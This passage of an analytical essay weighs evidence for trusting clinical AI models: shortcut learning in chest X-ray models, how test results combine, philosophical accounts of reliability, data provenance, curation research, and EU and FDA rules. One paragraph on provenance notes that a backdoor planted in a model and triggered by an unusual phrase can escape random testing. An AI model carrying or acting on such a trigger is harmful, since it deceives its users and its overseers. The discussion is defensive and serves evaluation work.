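Curation has a ratio above 1 because careful developers balance the confounders they know about. The ratio is still low because models also learn shortcuts from well-documented data, as they did from the cancer slides in TCGA.

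An internal test hardly distinguishes a model that learned a shortcut from one that learned the intended features, since the shortcut works on the held-out cases too. A very high score can even be a reason to trust a model less. In the engineered pneumonia cohorts, the models with the strongest hospital shortcut had the highest internal AUCs. The test is still worth running, because a model that fails it is useless whichever features it learned.

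External and editing tests provide stronger evidence because shortcut models often fail them. Some still pass an external test because their shortcut, such as a chest drain, is present at both hospitals, or pass an editing test because nobody thought to edit the cue they use. On the table's figures, 10% of sound models and 82% of shortcut models fail the external test, so a failure multiplies the odds that a model uses a shortcut by about eight.

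Odds of 30 to 1 mean a probability of about 97%, but that result depends on the hospital's starting odds. If a model was trained on one of the merged COVID-19 datasets, the starting odds might be 9 to 1 against it, and the same four findings would raise the probability to only about 77%.

### Why the factors seldom multiply

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are independent both among sound models and among models that rely on shortcuts. They rarely are, because when one test misses a shortcut, the next often misses it for the same reason.

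Suppose 18 of 100 shortcut models pass the external test because they detect chest drains, and the editing test changes only side markers and image borders. All 18 will pass the editing test too, since none of them uses markers or borders. Among sound models, 90% pass the external test and 80% of those pass the editing test, so 72% pass both. The combined ratio for the two tests is then 72/18, or 4, instead of 20. With the factor of 1.5 for curation, the final odds that the model is sound are 6 to 1, or about 86%.

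In this example, once the model has passed the external test, also passing the editing test slightly lowers the odds that it is sound, from 7.5 to 6, because every remaining shortcut model passes the editing test and a fifth of the sound ones do not. A hospital would learn more from a test aimed at the drains. Curation and testing can overlap in the same way, since a developer who balanced the data by hospital will tend to choose tests for hospital effects.

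Treating every model as either sound or a shortcut model is also a simplification. The jointly trained pneumonia model probably learned something about lungs as well as about hospitals. For a model like that, it is useful to ask how much of its accuracy would remain without the shortcut.

A local trial fits the table less well. A model that relies on a shortcut will pass if the shortcut works at the hospital running the trial, so the result may be weak evidence of which features the model uses. But the trial directly measures how often the model is right at that hospital, which is what the hospital most needs to know. Knowing which features the model uses helps predict how it will perform after the trial, when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients.

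### Trusting a process with a good record

Some philosophers hold that a good record can be enough to justify trusting a process, even if nobody knows how it works. On this view, called reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it is usually right (Conee and Feldman, *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*). According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, most people implicitly take this view of machine learning.

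Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for Trust* that scientists may believe a computer simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even though it involves too many steps for anyone to check. They use an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good cup of espresso makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

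Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for trusting a program's results: checking the program against its mathematics and against the world, comparing different models of the same system, the history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge weak by itself. They also go beyond ordinary reliabilism by asking researchers to give reasons for thinking these sources are reliable.

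*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the account to machine learning and includes practices for collecting and curating data among the indicators of reliability. Careful curation is therefore some reason for trust, but it is only one of many indicators. Durán treats each indicator as a matter of degree and says none can guarantee reliability for every algorithm.

Durán's main example is a neural network that sorted more than 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals, with an AUC of 0.954. Its developers had considered lighting, camera angle and clothing. They also retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing the network's outputs, however accurate they look, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions. The random-label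 test could not have ruled out a shortcut either, because randomizing the labels also breaks their link to any shortcut.

Reliabilists also have to specify which process must have the good record. Conee and Feldman call this the generality problem, and hospitals face it in practice. The jointly trained pneumonia model had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled patients but 0.805 at Mount Sinai. Both figures describe "reading chest X-rays with this model", but a doctor at Mount Sinai comparing two of her own patients should go by the Mount Sinai figure. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises the related problem of how justification for trusting a method extends to its results.

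### Asking for evidence about this model and this setting

Grote, Genin and Sullivan set a stricter standard in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. They say a test score's guarantee doesn't carry over to a new distribution, so researchers have to proceed by trial and error there, using outside data, knowledge of the field and repeated retraining. Even on the original distribution, the guarantee weakens if developers use the test set more than once.

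They have two main objections to Durán's approach. First, deep networks lack the theory that would supply formal checks. Second, expert acceptance is good evidence only in a field with settled standards, and machine learning is disrupting the standards of the fields that adopt it. Judges, for example, disagree about how much to rely on computed risk scores. His account may therefore presuppose the understanding of these models that it is meant to provide. For tools that support clinical decisions, Grote and colleagues say the ideal evidence is a randomised trial of whether clinicians decide better with the tool, though such trials have methodological problems too.

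The two sides are closer than this suggests. Durán asks for far more than a good score, and Grote and colleagues take seriously the view that nobody needs to look inside a model if it does well on data representative of its deployment and has good external safeguards. On either position, a hospital could not conclude that a model's outputs are correct in its own setting just because the data were carefully curated. A reliabilist needs a track record for the relevant process, and a dataset's description doesn't record the model's successes and failures.

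Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that reliability depends on the user. Their example is a rescue robot whose screen reads "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious, so the same output can lead the developer to reliable beliefs and the novice to unreliable ones. They also argue that higher stakes call for a higher standard. Odds of 30 to 1 might be enough to let a model decide which scans a radiologist reads first, but not to let it dismiss patients by itself.

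### The best case for provenance

The table's low ratio for curation applies to a typical model and a single question. Provenance evidence is more valuable for problems that tests can't easily detect. For example, training records can reveal benchmark contamination or show that a model with a known fault wrote some of the training text.

Provenance also helps testers decide what to check. A breakdown of iCAD's training images by scanner could have helped the Swiss clinics in this way. Provenance helps with ordinary software too. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its navigation software came from the earlier Ariane 4, where it had worked well. On the new rocket, the horizontal velocity became too large for the 16-bit format the software used to store it. An engineer who knew the software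 came from a rocket that flew differently would have had a specific reason to check larger values.

Durán uses the Ariane 5 case to answer an objection from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued that one serious error can destroy trust in a process even if it barely changes the success rate. Durán replies that such errors occur when some indicator of reliability is missing, incorrect or inadequate. For Ariane 5, that indicator was formal verification, a mathematical check of the code. The reply is reasonable, but the missing indicator is easier to identify after an accident than before it.

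Provenance can add the most when failures are rare, because testing for them takes so many cases. If a model fails on a share q of cases, the chance that n random test cases contain no failure is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that affects one case in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 cases with known answers, which may not exist for a disease that few hospitals see.

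Deliberately planted failures are even harder to find by testing. A backdoor triggered by one unusual phrase might never show up in random tests, however many are run. Knowing that some of the training text came from an untrusted source would at least narrow the search. A data record that shows no untrusted sources can't prove that no backdoor exists, but it may be the best evidence available before the first failure.

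### When selecting data improves a model

There is also theoretical support for the idea that choosing data well makes a better model. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, analyse a simple classifier that draws a straight boundary between two classes. An imperfect labeller supplies the training labels, and a separate imperfect selector decides which examples to keep. The labeller's quality is ρ, the cosine of the angle between the labeller's boundary and the true one, and its error rate is:

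error = arccos(ρ)/π

A labeller with ρ = 1 makes no errors. With ρ = 0.9, the angle is about 26 degrees and the labeller is wrong on about 14% of cases.

Dohmatob and colleagues prove that the best choice of examples to keep depends on the labeller. When data is plentiful and the labeller and selector are nearly perfect, it is best to keep the hard examples, which lie close to the boundary. If the labeller is poor but the selector is still excellent, it is best to keep the easy ones. Both results compare selections of the same size. When the team varied the share kept in simulations, always keeping the hardest examples, discarding data helped only when data was plentiful and the labeller was strong. In the other three situations tested, using all the data gave the lowest error.

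A model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples selected from a pool of 59,000 scored 56.7% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 53.3% for a model trained on the whole pool. But in separate work on the hardest AIME problems, training on 1,000 examples gave 28.4% and training on a million gave 64.9%. One proposed explanation is that the starting model was already strong on most problems and weak on the hardest, so aggressive selection helped with the first group and hurt with the second. The training sets came from different projects, so they may differ in more than size.

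This is good evidence for using curation to build models, but weaker evidence for trusting them. Whether the selection helped depends on the quality of the labeller and the selector, and nobody can measure either without correct answers. The same selection can also raise the average score while leaving the model worse on hard cases. The main results assume that training and test inputs have the same distribution, so they don't cover, for example, a hospital whose scanner differs from the one that produced the training data.

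### Taking the developer's word for it

A hospital can seldom inspect the training data, so it usually has only the developer's description of it. That description is a seller's claim about its own product, which makes it weaker evidence than the curation itself.

Suppose, as in the table, that 60% of sound models and 40% of shortcut models were trained on carefully curated data. Suppose also that 95% of developers who curated carefully say so, and that 60% of the others make the same claim. A hospital would then hear the claim about 81% of sound models and 74% of shortcut models. The ratio between the two rates falls from 1.5 to about 1.1, so the claim is close to no evidence. The developers need not be lying, since "carefully curated" has no fixed meaning and most teams believe they took care.

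Detailed documentation is harder to produce without doing the work it describes. Yalta and Yalta describe two common formats. A datasheet records a dataset's source, contents, collection method and intended use. A model card summarises how a model behaves, including its results for different groups and the test conditions. Both are most useful when they include details a buyer can check, such as the number of images from each scanner.

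Many developers disclose much less than this. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an academic project that scores large AI developers on what they make public. The average score was 40 out of 100 in its 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. The 2025 edition added new companies and new questions, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean any one company became less open. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects the companies were most secretive about.

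Schmidt and Blatt suggest relying on independent certifiers, because most users can't judge a technical description. A certifier would need a document they call a construction model, which lists the main design choices, the problems the developers expect in particular uses and the steps they have taken against them. An expert would then have examined the developer's claims. The certifier would still have to test the system with the people who will use it. For instance, the radiation map on the rescue robot can only detect radiation from solid objects, and a police officer who doesn't know this could walk into a contaminated room.

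### How the rules divide the work

The EU's AI Act does not let data governance stand in for testing. Three of its articles set separate duties for high-risk systems:

| Article | Duty | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Use training, validation and test data that meet quality criteria | Provenance |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions for use | Behavioural |
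| 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime | Behavioural, with room for shift audits |

A company that fully met Article 10 could still break Article 15 if its model was inaccurate. The third duty covers changes that a company can't foresee when meeting the first two, such as the scanner updates in Aberdeen.

None of this has much force yet, because the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems don't start until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned, according to Mills. The deadline for high-risk systems in products that other EU safety laws already cover is August 2028. Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it takes effect on the same dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Radiology software may have to satisfy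 both the medical device rules and the high-risk requirements, depending on its purpose and risk class, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026).

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". Yalta and Yalta instead object that such rules require institutions to justify their training data but give them little help in choosing and combining sources.

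In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides the work in a similar way, partly through guidance that does not bind companies. Its draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommends that a company describe how it collected and labelled its data and how well the data represent the intended patients. It also recommends testing on independent data, reporting results for subgroups and planning how to monitor the device in use. Under separate guidance from December 2024, a company can describe in advance which changes it expects to make to a model and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, those changes need no new application.

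The evidence behind devices already on the market is often thinner than this suggests. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* cites an analysis of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2024, 723 of them for radiology. Documents were available for 717 of the radiology devices. They reported clinical testing for 208 devices (29%), testing that included a human working with the device for 56 (8%), and prospective testing, on patients enrolled after the study began, for 33 (5%). Some companies may have done studies that the documents leave out, but a hospital relying on the documents would have to find out for itself how most of these devices perform on new patients and with its own staff.
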